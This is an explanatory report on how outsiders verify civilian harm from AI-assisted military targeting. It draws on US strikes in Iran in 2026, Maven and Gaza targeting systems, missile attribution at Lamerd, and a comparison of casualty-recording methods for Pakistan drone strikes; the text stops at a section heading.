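# Independent verification of harms from military AI when governments control the data

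## What has to be checked, and who holds the records

An AI targeting system is software that uses machine learning to find, rank or recommend targets for attack, normally for a person to approve. The United States has used such systems in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and Israel has used them in Gaza. Governments that field these systems tend to describe them as precise, but they also hold most of the evidence needed to check that claim, including the surveillance video, the target files, the approvals, and the military's own reviews of what each strike hit. In independent verification, people outside the armed forces, such as journalists, casualty recorders, auditors, courts and international investigators, try to test official statements against evidence they gather themselves or compel governments to release.

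Suppose a commander says that his AI tools are accurate and that few civilians have died. What would an outsider need in order to check those claims? The American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 comes close to this case. In an 11 March video reported by DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East), credited the campaign's progress to "lethality, precision and rapid innovation". He also described AI tools that turn hours or days of work into seconds, but didn't name any of them. On 14 May he told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that he had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions.

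Senator Kirsten Gillibrand then asked about press reports that strikes had hit 22 schools. Cooper replied that there was "no way that we can corroborate that" and that he had no indication of it. When asked directly, he said his command had not investigated. Five days later he told another hearing that he and his staff had spent the weekend on all 39 incidents in the press report. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, they had matched only one to an American strike, the school already under investigation. In April, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) sent the Defense Secretary a letter that put confirmed civilian deaths in the war at more than 1,700.

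These numbers are hard to compare. The senators' total covers Israeli attacks as well as American ones. Cooper's "one" counts investigations, and the incident investigated, at a girls' school in Minab, killed 175 people according to the Iranian government. The denominator also varies. Cooper spoke of 13,629 munitions to one senator and of more than 13,000 strikes to another, while the Miami Herald (2026), carrying a New York Times story, reported more than 13,600 strikes. A single strike may use several munitions. The weekend review presumably compared the press reports with CENTCOM's own list of strikes, and outsiders cannot repeat that comparison without the list.

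### Harm, accuracy and cause

Official statements of this kind usually mix three claims: one about harm (how many civilians the strikes killed or injured), one about accuracy (how often the system was right) and one about cause (whether the AI made the harm larger or smaller than it would otherwise have been). Proving one of these claims does little to prove the others.

Outsiders can verify harm more easily than the other things that have to be checked. They have to establish that a strike happened, which force carried it out, who died, and which of the dead were civilians. They can get much of this information from witnesses, hospitals and cemeteries, without the attacker's help.

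A death toll doesn't show how accurately a system identifies targets. The system may correctly identify a commander, but the strike might still kill the family next door. It may also mistake an empty warehouse for an arms depot, and the strike might kill nobody. To calculate the system's accuracy, a checker needs its full output, including the suggestions that people rejected, and reliable information about what each person or object really was. The checker also needs to count false alarms and missed targets separately, which statisticians express as precision and recall.

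An accuracy rate also means little unless the task is specified. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites reports that in 2024 the algorithms of Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting program, correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. These rates don't measure whether a commander may lawfully attack that tank at that moment, given the people beside it.

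Cause is the hardest of the three to check. A checker would have to know which strikes used AI, what it contributed to each, and what the same force would have done without it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* presents the argument that AI could make the vetting of targets faster and more accurate, giving commanders more assurance that they can limit civilian deaths. But *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) cites reporting from Gaza that systems built to generate large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm.

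*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Civilian harm rose, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This undercuts the claim that AI has already been shown to reduce civilian harm. It is weaker evidence that the software caused the increase, because looser rules or a faster pace of strikes would also raise the figures. For Iraq and Syria, Shabibi notes, the number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified, so even a crude comparison of strikes with and without it is impossible.

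### Who may lawfully be a target

Whether a system was right about a person depends partly on law. International humanitarian law, the law of war, protects civilians from attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting. A civilian is anyone who is not a member of armed forces or an organised armed group. Buildings and vehicles are lawful targets only if they are military objectives.

Two further duties apply even when the target is lawful. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify the target. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Both rules are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers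 the rules customary law, which binds every state.

Whether an attacker complied with the rules on precaution and proportionality depends on what it knew and expected beforehand, and the evidence for that is in its own files. The number of civilians killed does not by itself prove a violation or compliance. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping checks. If that reading of "feasible" precautions is correct, the time a reviewer spent on a target is legally relevant and worth knowing.

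### The path of a target and the records it leaves

The systems at issue here mostly analyse data and make recommendations, unlike autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets themselves. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that this difference has led people to underestimate the systems' influence on decisions. She describes a six-phase military targeting cycle, from the commander's objectives to an assessment after the strike, with AI used mainly when staff develop targets, analyse the available weapons and carry out the mission.

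The table follows one target, such as a vehicle that a drone has filmed on a road, and lists the records a checker should ask for. Armed forces differ in what they keep, so some of these records may not exist. Together, the entries make up the strike record.

| Step | What happens | Record to ask for | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Drones, satellites and intercepts supply images and signals | Raw footage and data, with time and place | Military and intelligence agencies |
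| Target nomination | Software flags the vehicle; software or an analyst proposes it for attack | Software version, input, score and time of the flag; target file | Military; contractor for design and test results; nobody, if the system keeps no log |
| Human review | Analysts compare the nomination with other intelligence | Vetting notes, time spent, rejected nominations | Military; nobody, if reviewers write down no reasons |
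| Approval | A commander, often with a lawyer, weighs expected civilian harm | Estimate of civilian harm, legal advice, order | Military |
| Strike | A crew or unit fires | Time, coordinates, weapon, video | Military |
| Battle damage assessment | The military reviews what it hit and whom it killed | Damage report; sometimes a separate inquiry into civilian harm | Military |

The nomination step has only one row, but it involves several algorithms chained together, with flaws in each carried into the next, according to Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. (Her account appears with *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, published by the institute, a research group in New York.) A log of the final recommendation alone would not be enough to locate a fault. Human Rights Watch lists several reasons why people cannot see how an output was produced: it comes without a readable explanation,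 nobody knows what data went in, the components interact, the government or company keeps secrets, or the users documented nothing. Declassification would remove the secrecy, but it would not explain the model's output or supply notes that a reviewer never took.

Human review is the safeguard officials cite most. Cooper said in March that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. A log of approvals would confirm that somebody pressed a button, but not that they had reviewed the target carefully. GZERO Media (2026) relays the journalist Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little information about why the machine had flagged each target. In Gaza, Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person nominated by a system called Lavender, according to +972 Magazine reporting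 cited by Human Rights Watch. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. To test whether it is, investigators would need the time spent on each decision, the share of nominations that reviewers rejected, and a copy of what reviewers saw on their screens.

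Some records are never made because nobody has the job of making them. Cooper confirmed to the Senate Armed Services Committee that CENTCOM's civilian harm team had gone from ten posts to one. He added that the other nine people now work elsewhere in the command and that dozens, if not hundreds, of staff help limit civilian harm. If so, those staff still had not looked into the 22 schools until a senator asked.

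### What outsiders hold

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student, died on the night of 2–3 February 2024, when an American strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. The fullest account is *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm. His family and CENTCOM hold different evidence. The family has a photograph of the car, his brother's memory of identifying the remains, and a letter of condolence from the US Defense Department with no information about how the strike came about. CENTCOM has the analysts' vetting and the estimate of civilian harm, which outsiders cannot examine. It told reporters for The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* that it had found no errors in either.

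The family has strong evidence of the harm, and the military concedes the death, but the family's evidence cannot show whether AI was involved. CENTCOM's chief technology officer had said that month that machine learning helped to identify the targets of that night's strikes, of which there were more than 85. When the reporters asked about al-Rawi, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and reports that none of them examined the technology used to choose the target. Either nobody kept a record linking AI recommendations to deaths, or the people who investigate deaths do not look for one. A partial fix may already exist. The US agency that analyses satellite imagery puts a standard label on intelligence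 products generated by AI, and if that label stayed with the target file, an investigator could find it later.

For most strikes, outsiders have more evidence than a single family's papers. Neighbours and survivors can give the time and describe the aircraft. Hospitals and morgues list the wounded and the dead, cemeteries record burials, and relatives post names and photographs online, often within hours. Satellite images date the damage, and weapon fragments can identify the type of munition and sometimes its maker. In *Civilian Harm, Accountability, and the Battle for Truth*, published by CIPS, a policy research centre in Ottawa, an Airwars researcher observes that almost every major attack now leaves such a digital footprint.

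Governments make little use of it. According to the same article, the United Kingdom still says it has evidence of killing only one civilian in its decade-long campaign against Islamic State, and a British foreign secretary blamed an "opaque and contested information environment" for the lack of British assessments in Gaza. The complaint is partly fair, since armed groups and governments under attack also have reasons to distort the figures. That is a reason to check each report, as casualty recorders do.

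### The case for secrecy

Governments have real reasons to withhold strike records. A target file may expose an informant or reveal that a particular phone was being monitored. Video reveals a sensor's image quality and range. A list of the conditions in which the software fails would help people hide from it. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys are already known to hinder Maven. Details of an ongoing operation can get soldiers killed. At the May hearing, Cooper reserved intelligence assessments and the performance of new American drones for closed sessions, but invited senators and their staff to his headquarters to see how targeting works.

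Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had heard the classified version, told him that the vast majority of it should be made public because adversaries already knew a lot of it. His objection is strongest for basic facts such as a strike's date and place, which the people it hit and their armed forces already know. A military can also publish its own estimate of how many civilians it killed without disclosing a source. Secrecy is easier to justify for an informant's name or raw video. Commercial confidentiality, which Human Rights Watch also lists among the obstacles, protects a company's product and deserves less weight than a soldier's safety.

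The best precedent for working around such secrecy is the dispute over American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Outside groups built databases of the dead from published reports, while officials held the video and gave much lower figures. The government eventually released some totals of its own, so researchers can compare the two sides' methods. The precedent is weak on AI, because a software recommendation leaves no evidence at the site comparable to a missile's crater, fragments and bodies. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, American helicopters hit a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha, killing two farm workers and maiming a third. The survivor told his story to American public radio that year. Only in 2026 did a book by Manson, which Shabibi cites, reveal that Maven had detected a vehicle that human observers missed,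 before the commander called in the attack.

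## Establishing that a strike happened and who carried it out

Attribution means establishing which armed force carried out a strike. It comes early in an investigation because investigators need to know whose missile landed before they can tell which government to ask for the target file.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles exploded over Lamerd, a town of about 30,000 people in southern Iran. One burst above a sports hall where girls were practising volleyball. Iranian officials reported 21 deaths. In September a UN fact-finding mission reported that 22 civilians had died, according to an Associated Press story published by Naharnet, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission also found "grounds to believe" that the weapons were Precision Strike Missiles (PrSMs), new American ballistic missiles that had not been used in combat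 before this war (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). CENTCOM denies that American forces struck the town.

### Fixing the place and the time

Investigators save the evidence first, because people delete posts and platforms remove them. A usable copy includes the web address, the time of posting and the time of capture. Many investigators also compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The original file is also worth finding, because the published version may have been edited. In most frames of the two Lamerd clips that Iran released, somebody had enlarged the missile to make it easier to see, which later mattered a great deal in the dispute over its size.

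The next step is geolocation, which means matching the buildings, roads and skyline in a picture to satellite images until only one spot fits. Thomas, Jalali and Sardarizadeh (2026), of the BBC's verification team, geolocated security camera footage that shows a missile just before it explodes over a residential area.

Time is harder to establish. A camera's clock may be wrong, and the upload time shows only the latest that the footage could have been recorded. Shadows help, because the height of an object divided by the length of its shadow is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. If a 10-metre wall casts a 10-metre shadow, the sun is at 45 degrees. At a known place and date, the sun is at that angle at most twice, and the direction of the shadow shows whether it was morning or afternoon.

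Satellite images narrow down the date of a strike. If a building is whole in one image and damaged in the next, it was damaged in between. Older images also help establish what a building was. The New York Times (2026) found that a wall had separated the Lamerd sports hall from a neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) for at least 15 years. Google Maps and Apple Maps both identified the hall as a civilian facility.

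By the end of March, the Times had verified video of two strikes in the attack and of a plume of smoke from a possible third. By 3 April, Thomas, Sardarizadeh and Jalali (2026) had confirmed three strikes, at the sports hall, in a residential area and near an educational centre.

A week later The New York Times (2026) checked the 21 names published by Tasnim, a semi-official Iranian news agency, against footage of coffins, recordings of funeral speeches and social media. One of the dead was an engineer who lived in Norway and was visiting Lamerd on paternity leave. His employer, the risk management company Det Norske Veritas, confirmed his death, so at least that entry doesn't depend on Iranian media. Summaries of the toll need checking as well. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) gives a combined total of 22 people killed and injured, which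 is hard to reconcile with the 110 injured that local health officials reported.

### Identifying the weapon

Fragments are often the best evidence of what a weapon was. GIJN's *Guide to Investigating Tech and AI in Modern Warfare* advises journalists to photograph every serial number, batch code and maker's logo, because investigators can sometimes match them to export and procurement records. In Lamerd, footage showed warped metal on a street, but several experts consulted by the BBC could not identify it. The identification of the missile therefore rests on its appearance, the way it exploded and the marks it left.

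*New US missile left wide path of death and destruction* (Frankel, 2026) explains that a PrSM explodes above its target and throws out tens of thousands of tungsten pellets. This fits the Lamerd videos, which show fireballs in midair, and the photographs, which show walls and ground covered in small, closely packed holes and no large craters. But the PrSM was new, and an analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes told the BBC that there was "nothing to compare it to". Experts could therefore compare the damage only with descriptions of the warhead, not with earlier strikes.

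CENTCOM (2026) responded on 31 March with a claim that outsiders could test. It said that a PrSM is 13 feet (4.0 metres) long and that the missile in the video appeared to be twice as long, consistent with an Iranian Hoveyzeh cruise missile.

The missile expert Lewis, in *it really looks like a prsm*, measured it. He needed a building in the same picture whose height and distance from the camera he could work out, and he got the height from the building's shadow in satellite images. He then calculated a conversion factor for the camera, which he calls its effective focal length:

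effective focal length = (building's height in pixels × its distance) ÷ its real height

For the first camera the building was 7.15 metres tall, 166 metres away and 70 pixels high, which gives a factor of about 1,620. The same relation, turned round, gives the size of the missile:

missile's length = (its length in pixels × its distance) ÷ effective focal length

The explosion was about 226 metres from that camera, so each pixel covers roughly 14 centimetres and the missile's length works out to 4.45 metres. The second camera gave 4.68 metres. Lewis's overall estimate is 4.6 metres, give or take 0.7. That range includes the PrSM, especially as motion blur makes a fast object look longer, but excludes the Hoveyzeh, which is slightly more than 6 metres long. Twice the length of a PrSM would be about 8 metres, too long even for the Hoveyzeh. Lewis suggests that CENTCOM may have measured the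 enlarged frames, in which the missile appears up to 6.55 metres long.

His list of uncertainties leaves out the missile's angle to the camera. A missile pointing partly towards or away from the camera looks shorter than it is, so a 6-metre missile turned 40 degrees out of the picture plane would also measure 4.6 metres. Two cameras in different places gave nearly the same length, which makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

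The shape is better evidence. The Hoveyzeh has wings and a jet engine under its body, and the Janes analyst said both would be visible from any angle, but neither is distinguishable in the footage. Finer details are less dependable. In the BBC's first report, the analysts took the lack of visible controls on the nose as a sign of a PrSM. In the second, an expert from another firm, McKenzie Intelligence, saw "canard fins", which normally sit near the nose. The video is probably too blurred to settle that point.

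### From the weapon to the force that fired it

Once investigators have identified the weapon, they list the forces that own it and look for other explanations. Australia has bought PrSMs and Britain has set aside money for them, but the only known launches in this war were American. The table gives the main rival explanations for Lamerd.

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Iranian Hoveyzeh missiles went astray | No visible wings or engine; experts know of no Hoveyzeh that bursts in midair; three explosions close together |
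| Israel fired the missiles | Israel denies striking that far south that day; experts know of no Israeli missile that bursts in midair |
| The weapon was a GMLRS-ER, an American guided rocket that looks similar | Its range is 93 miles, so someone would have had to fire it from inside Iran |
| Another owner fired PrSMs | No known launches by anyone but the United States |

There is also direct evidence of American involvement. CENTCOM posted what munitions experts identified as a PrSM launch on 1 March and soon afterwards announced the missile's first use in combat. Senior American officers had said that US forces were operating in southern Iran in the opening days. An unnamed US official told the Times in March that the missile was a PrSM. According to Truthout's *Evidence Challenges US Account of Deadly Strike in Iran* (2026), the newspaper's April analysis drew on three US officials and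 on a flight path leading back towards an area where American forces were based. The officials' accounts are hard to weigh because readers can't tell whether the officials had seen launch records or only publicly available videos. A Pentagon map of the first 100 hours of the war marks the area around Lamerd, but it adds little because it shows Iranian air defences as well as strikes.

CENTCOM's denial deserves some weight because CENTCOM, unlike its critics, has the launch records. The denial is also categorical, covering any American strike on the city or within 30 miles of it that day. But the only evidence CENTCOM offered was the missile's length and outline, and that evidence looks wrong. When the BBC sent it the experts' objections, CENTCOM had "nothing to add". Months later it repeated the denial to the Associated Press, citing its earlier review, which it has not published.

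The intended target is still unclear. The obvious candidate is the IRGC compound beside the sports hall, but it looked undamaged in a satellite image from 9 March. Neither Airwars nor the Associated Press found any report of military deaths. The Times could not tell whether the attackers meant to hit the hall, chose the wrong target or had a faulty missile. This leaves the cause of the strike open, but it does not make it more likely that the missile was a Hoveyzeh.

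The evidence that the missiles were PrSMs fired by the United States is strong. It is not quite as strong as the number of experts suggests, because many of them studied the same clips, and the footage of the missile in flight came through Iranian media close to the state. CENTCOM disputes which missile that footage shows but has not called it fake. The UN mission asked American officials for information and a meeting but got no response (Lotz, 2026, *UN report*). Lawyers have since criticised the mission's case that the attack was a war crime, but that is a separate question from who fired the missiles. One critique, Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), describes the strikes the mission examined as American.

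The log of PrSM launches for 28 February would probably settle the matter if it listed each missile's launch time, aim point and serial number. If every missile fired that day landed elsewhere, CENTCOM is right. The United States may have a good reason to hide the launch sites, since an analyst at McKenzie noted that the country had fired PrSMs from an unnamed Gulf country. But it could release the times and aim points without the launch sites, or show the full log to a cleared inspector. Iran could help by giving an independent laboratory the original camera files, some pellets and any wreckage with a serial number.

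### What keeps investigators away

Outsiders cannot collect a pellet from Lamerd without Iran's permission. A government that controls the site also decides when visitors come, whom they meet and what its officials remove beforehand. Remote investigation avoids some of these restrictions, but it needs people at the site who can send pictures out. On 11 March the UN mission warned that continuing internet shutdowns were increasing the risks to civilians (Center for Human Rights in Iran, *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran's Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen*, 2026). The BBC identified the missile almost four weeks after the attack. Services such as NetBlocks and Cloudflare Radar track shutdowns, and investigators should consult them before treating a lack of reports from a town as a sign that nothing happened there.

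Satellite companies can also withhold images. In March 2026, Planet Labs, an American company that photographs most of the Earth's land every day, began delaying its images of the region by two weeks. In April it told customers that, at the US government's request, it would withhold them indefinitely. This gave one side in the war influence over the images that outsiders would use to check its strikes. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites publish free images, but each pixel covers 10 metres of ground, which is enough to show a burnt-out block but far too coarse to show pellet holes in a wall.

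In Gaza, the main obstacle was getting to the strike sites. From October 2023, Israel kept foreign reporters out except on trips escorted by its army, where they could not choose which sites to visit. Palestinian journalists reported from inside Gaza at great risk, and investigators abroad relied on their footage and on phone interviews.

The Pentagon's press rules of October 2025 affect evidence from insiders, who may be the only sources who have seen a launch record. Reporters could lose their building passes under the rules for seeking information that officials had not approved for release, even if it was unclassified. Most large news organisations gave up their passes instead of signing them. Officials still talked to the Times about Lamerd, but the rules made it riskier and harder for reporters to find such people.

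### False and misleading evidence

The most common fake is a real picture of a different event. A reverse image search finds earlier copies, and if one of them was published before the strike, the picture can't be of the strike. Geolocation shows that many of the rest were taken somewhere else.

AI-generated pictures have no earlier original to find, and they can start circulating without anyone intending to deceive. EconoTimes' *Airwars Lists 21 to 23 Civilian Deaths in Disputed Iran Strike* (2026) carries a picture of damage at the Lamerd sports hall that its caption labels as AI-generated. A copy without the caption would be convincing false evidence. Because image generators keep improving, it is better to check a picture against other cameras, satellite images and photographs by people with no connection to the source than to look for visual glitches. The two Lamerd clips pass a demanding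 version of this test, since Lewis's measurements from separate cameras agree to within a quarter of a metre.

Somebody can also easily move a fragment from one site to another. Investigators therefore check whether it fits the damage around it, whether it appears in photographs from the first hours, and whether the same piece appears in photographs from another site. The Lamerd case depends on pellet marks across several streets, which would be much harder to stage than a single piece of metal.

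Witnesses may be afraid to speak or may repeat what local officials want to hear. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) relied partly on a resident who passed on accounts from four people with direct knowledge of the attack, and it withheld his real name for his security. In September 2026 the UN fact-finding mission urged Iran to withdraw a bill that would criminalize routine contact with people abroad, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Urges Iran to Withdraw Bill Criminalizing Contact* (2026). Investigators can interview people separately, seek out those who have left the country, and compare each account with the physical evidence. Details that embarrass the local authorities, such as a military compound beside a sports hall, are more credible than details that help them.

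The hardest errors to catch come from weapons that several forces use. GIJN cites an Amnesty investigation in Sudan that traced Chinese-made guided munitions to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, almost certainly by way of the United Arab Emirates. The maker's name alone would have suggested the wrong country. The American and Israeli air forces both drop bombs with American guidance kits, so if both were attacking a city, investigators may not be able to tell from a fragment whose bomb it was. Serial numbers can help if export records show which country received that batch. Otherwise investigators have to rely on the areas each force said it was attacking and on each one's denials. If those don't identify the attacker, the accurate finding is "American or Israeli", and narrowing it further would require both countries' strike logs.

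## Counting the dead from published reports

Casualty recording means listing deaths one by one, with the date, place, source and, where possible, the name of each person. Recorders prefer to work from burial records, hospital lists and interviews near the site. Very few outsiders could do that in the tribal areas of north-west Pakistan, where the CIA began drone strikes in June 2004. The CIA did not officially acknowledge the campaign, Pakistan published no regular count, and the US government released no totals until 2016. Three groups therefore counted the dead mainly from press reports. They read many of the same articles but reached very different totals. For 2011, one group counted at least 3 civilian deaths and another at least 68.

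### Three databases and their rules

The New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, relied entirely on news organisations. *Drone Wars* (Bergen 2013), the project head's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, lists 16 of them, including the main wire services and five Pakistani outlets. The researchers classified the dead as militants or civilians if two or more reports described them that way, and as "unknown" if the reports were too contradictory.

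Singh (2013), in *A Meta-Study of Drone Strike Casualties*, quotes another New America rule for vague reports. If an article mentioned "some" civilians without a number, and no other source gave one, New America counted a third of that article's dead as civilians or unknowns. If an article reported twelve dead, including "some" women, four would be counted this way. Anyone who applies the rule gets the same answer, but there is no evidence that a third is closer to the truth than a tenth or a half.

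The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, used more kinds of evidence. According to its *Covert US strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia* (2011), its journalists added court filings, leaked documents and their own field investigations to the press reports, a few of which were in Urdu. They ignored casualty figures from one newspaper, the Pakistan Observer, because they did not find them credible. If only one source reported a strike, they listed it but left its dead out of the totals.

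When credible sources disagreed about how many people had died, the Bureau dropped early figures that later reports had replaced, then recorded the lowest and highest numbers that remained. If only one source reported civilian deaths, or if other sources contradicted it, the Bureau used what it called the 0-X formula, in which the minimum was zero and the maximum, X, was the highest number anyone reported.

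After a strike on 21 February 2011, for example, some outlets said the dead were militants. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, put the toll at 11, and villagers told it that all the victims were local people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pakistan* dataset for that year lists 0 to 11 civilian deaths for the strike, so the villagers' claim raised the year's maximum by 11 without changing the minimum. The Bureau kept no tally of militants because the word has no accepted legal definition.

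The Long War Journal, a project of another Washington think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, published the least about its method. Singh found little more than a list of news outlets. The journal's managing editor, Bill Roggio, wrote an article about each strike, often from one or two news reports, and sorted the dead into fighters and civilians. When reports disagreed, he used the number he trusted most. He was mainly interested in whom the CIA was attacking and where, not in civilian deaths. The Long War Journal (2009) put the civilian share of deaths at 10 percent, but called this a low-end estimate and said that 30 percent was plausible.

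Ranges reflect the uncertainty in press reports better than single numbers do, but they are easy to misread when added up over a year. The minimum of the Bureau's annual range is correct only if the lowest credible report was right about every strike, and the maximum only if the highest always was, both of which are unlikely. The true number could also be above the maximum if reporters never heard about some of the deaths, so the range is not a margin of error. Estimating unreported deaths requires statistical methods that a press tally lacks.

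### Columbia's recount

To test the trackers, the Human Rights Clinic at Columbia Law School recounted the deaths from every reported drone strike in Pakistan in 2011, using the sources that the three groups had listed (Grut and Shah, 2012, *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*). In the table, the figures for the Bureau and New America are Columbia's sums of each group's strike-by-strike entries, and those for the Long War Journal are its own published totals.

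| Count for 2011 | Civilian deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia recount | 72–155 | 456–661 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 68–157 | 473–669 |
| Long War Journal | 30 | 435 |
| New America Foundation | 3–9, plus 32–66 "unknown" | 366–599 |

Columbia's minimum count of civilian deaths is 24 times New America's. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Counting the bodies in the Pakistani drone campaign* (2012) described this as an underestimate of 2,300 percent, but a count can't be more than 100 percent too low. Columbia's minimum is 2,300 percent higher than New America's, which makes New America's 96 percent lower.

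Much of the gap came from how many articles each group read. The Bureau usually read the most and the Long War Journal the fewest. New America missed a strike on 26 October that reportedly killed 13 to 22 people, because the news did not come out until two days later, when the injured reached a hospital. Unlike the other two groups, the Bureau also counted evidence from outside the press, such as its own fieldwork.

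Counts also depended on whether trackers updated their reports. For a strike on 15 June, the Long War Journal reported five dead militants, citing the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Two days later Dawn identified four of the dead as civilians, but the Journal's article still had the old figure. Local people blocked roads with the coffins in protest, and the Bureau later listed a driver, a pharmacist and a student among the victims.

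The remaining cause was that trackers disregarded figures in reports they had listed. One strike on 11 July killed at least 5 people and another killed at least 10. New America gave a combined minimum of 7, which it took from a BBC report that covered only one of the strikes.

Grut and Shah also graded how well the reports identified the dead. An identification was strong if a report named the person or an investigation on the ground supported it, medium if it had more than one original source, such as an official and a resident, and weak if it had only one. They counted any number of anonymous officials as one source. They rated 56 of the minimum 72 civilians as strongly identified (78 percent), but only 105 of the minimum 330 militants (32 percent). New America and the Long War Journal had thus accepted weak evidence that people were militants while leaving out much stronger evidence of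 civilian deaths. Part of the difference may be that civilians' families are more willing to give names to reporters.

Grut and Shah warn that the recount "does not purport to be reliable" as a count of the people who actually died. It measures how many credibly reported deaths the trackers left out, and almost all of the reports were in English. Its close agreement with the Bureau is weaker support than it looks, because the two teams discussed individual strikes before publication, each changed some of its figures, and Columbia accepted the Bureau's fieldwork as evidence. But the recount is good evidence that the figure of 3 to 9 civilians poorly summarized what the press had reported.

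New America then revised its count for 2011, which by July 2013, Singh reports, was 57 to 65 civilians plus 32 to 37 unknown. Bergen had given the Senate nearly the same numbers in April, but he did not explain the revision when he described the database there. New America seems mostly to have relabelled deaths it had already counted. Its maximum for all deaths rose only from 599 to 604, while its maximum for civilians rose by 56 and its maximums for unknowns and militants fell by 29 and 22. The minimum for all deaths rose by 26, so the researchers probably revised some death counts as well as labels.

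Columbia's criticism may have prompted this. New America had already altered entries in August 2012, after Columbia sent it a list of discrepancies, although Grut and Shah did not know whether their list was the reason. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *CNN expert's civilian drone death numbers don't add up* (2012) reports that Bergen and a colleague put the civilian share of deaths in 2011 at 7 percent in March 2012 and 5.5 percent in June. The August changes lowered the 2011 share to about 1 percent, and Singh's calculation from the July 2013 figures puts it at 9 to 17 percent.

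### One strike under three sets of rules

At about 10:45 a.m. on 17 March 2011, missiles from an American drone hit a jirga, a traditional assembly of elders, at a bus depot in Datta Khel, North Waziristan. Several dozen men were sitting in two circles to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. A Pakistani brigadier later said the army had known about the gathering for ten days.

The same-day article, the Long War Journal's *US Predators strike again in al Qaeda stronghold of Datta Khel* (2011), drew on conflicting accounts. Geo News reported 14 dead "militants" and Al Jazeera 35 Taliban fighters. Dawn and Reuters put the toll at 22 to 25 without saying who the dead were, and the provincial governor said they included tribal elders and police. The article did not choose between these accounts, so Grut and Shah entered the strike as 14 to 35 deaths, with 0 to 35 civilians. The Journal's articles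 on all other strikes that year reported a total of 3 civilian deaths. Since its published total for the year was 30, Roggio presumably counted about 27 of the Datta Khel dead as civilians eventually.

New America's rules could have produced any of its three labels, because at least two outlets had called the dead militants, at least two had carried statements that they were civilians, and the accounts plainly contradicted each other. In 2012 its researchers used "unknown", and they cannot have entered more than 9 civilians, their maximum for the whole year. Grut and Shah found that New America listed only officials as original sources, although villagers, Taliban members and relatives' court documents were also available. Under the one-third rule, New America would have entered about 12 civilians if the only mention of civilians had been an article reporting 35 dead, "some" of them civilians.

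The Bureau's dataset lists 26 to 42 deaths, including 19 to 41 civilians. Geo's early figure of 14 had no effect on the range because the Bureau kept adding sources for years. The minimum for all deaths matches a claim by Taliban sources that 26 people died, 12 of them Taliban members. The maximum matches the account of Gul Ahmed, a farmer who told the Associated Press that there were 42 coffins at the funeral and named the victims. An internal Pakistani record, which the Bureau published in 2014, lists 41 dead and notes the fear that all were local tribesmen.

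| Tracker | Evidence used | Entry for Datta Khel |
|---|---|---|
| Long War Journal | A few same-day reports | 14–35 deaths, status left open; later probably about 27 civilians |
| New America Foundation, in 2012 | Press reports quoting officials | "Unknown", with at most 9 civilians |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Press, fieldwork, affidavits, leaked record | 26–42 deaths, 19–41 of them civilians |

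Even the Bureau's wide range doesn't cover every claim. Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013), a reconstruction made with the Bureau's help, gives at least 43 civilian deaths. Its researchers geolocated the site from witness statements, but that method can't establish how many people died. American officials told the Associated Press that the toll was roughly half of what villagers claimed, or about 21, judging by how many people they could see on their surveillance feed. They also said that all of the men were legitimate targets. The video would probably show how many people were sitting in the two circles, but not which of them were fighters.

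Most strikes had far fewer sources. On 30 October 2011, missiles hit a vehicle in the same area. The Long War Journal used two reports and recorded six militants killed. New America used six reports and recorded 3 to 6 people of unknown status killed. The Bureau used 12 and recorded 4 to 6 deaths, including four civilians. Residents had said from the start that four of the dead were chromite miners, and the New York Times named three more of the victims in March 2012. Columbia agreed with the Bureau.

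### Who supplied the reports

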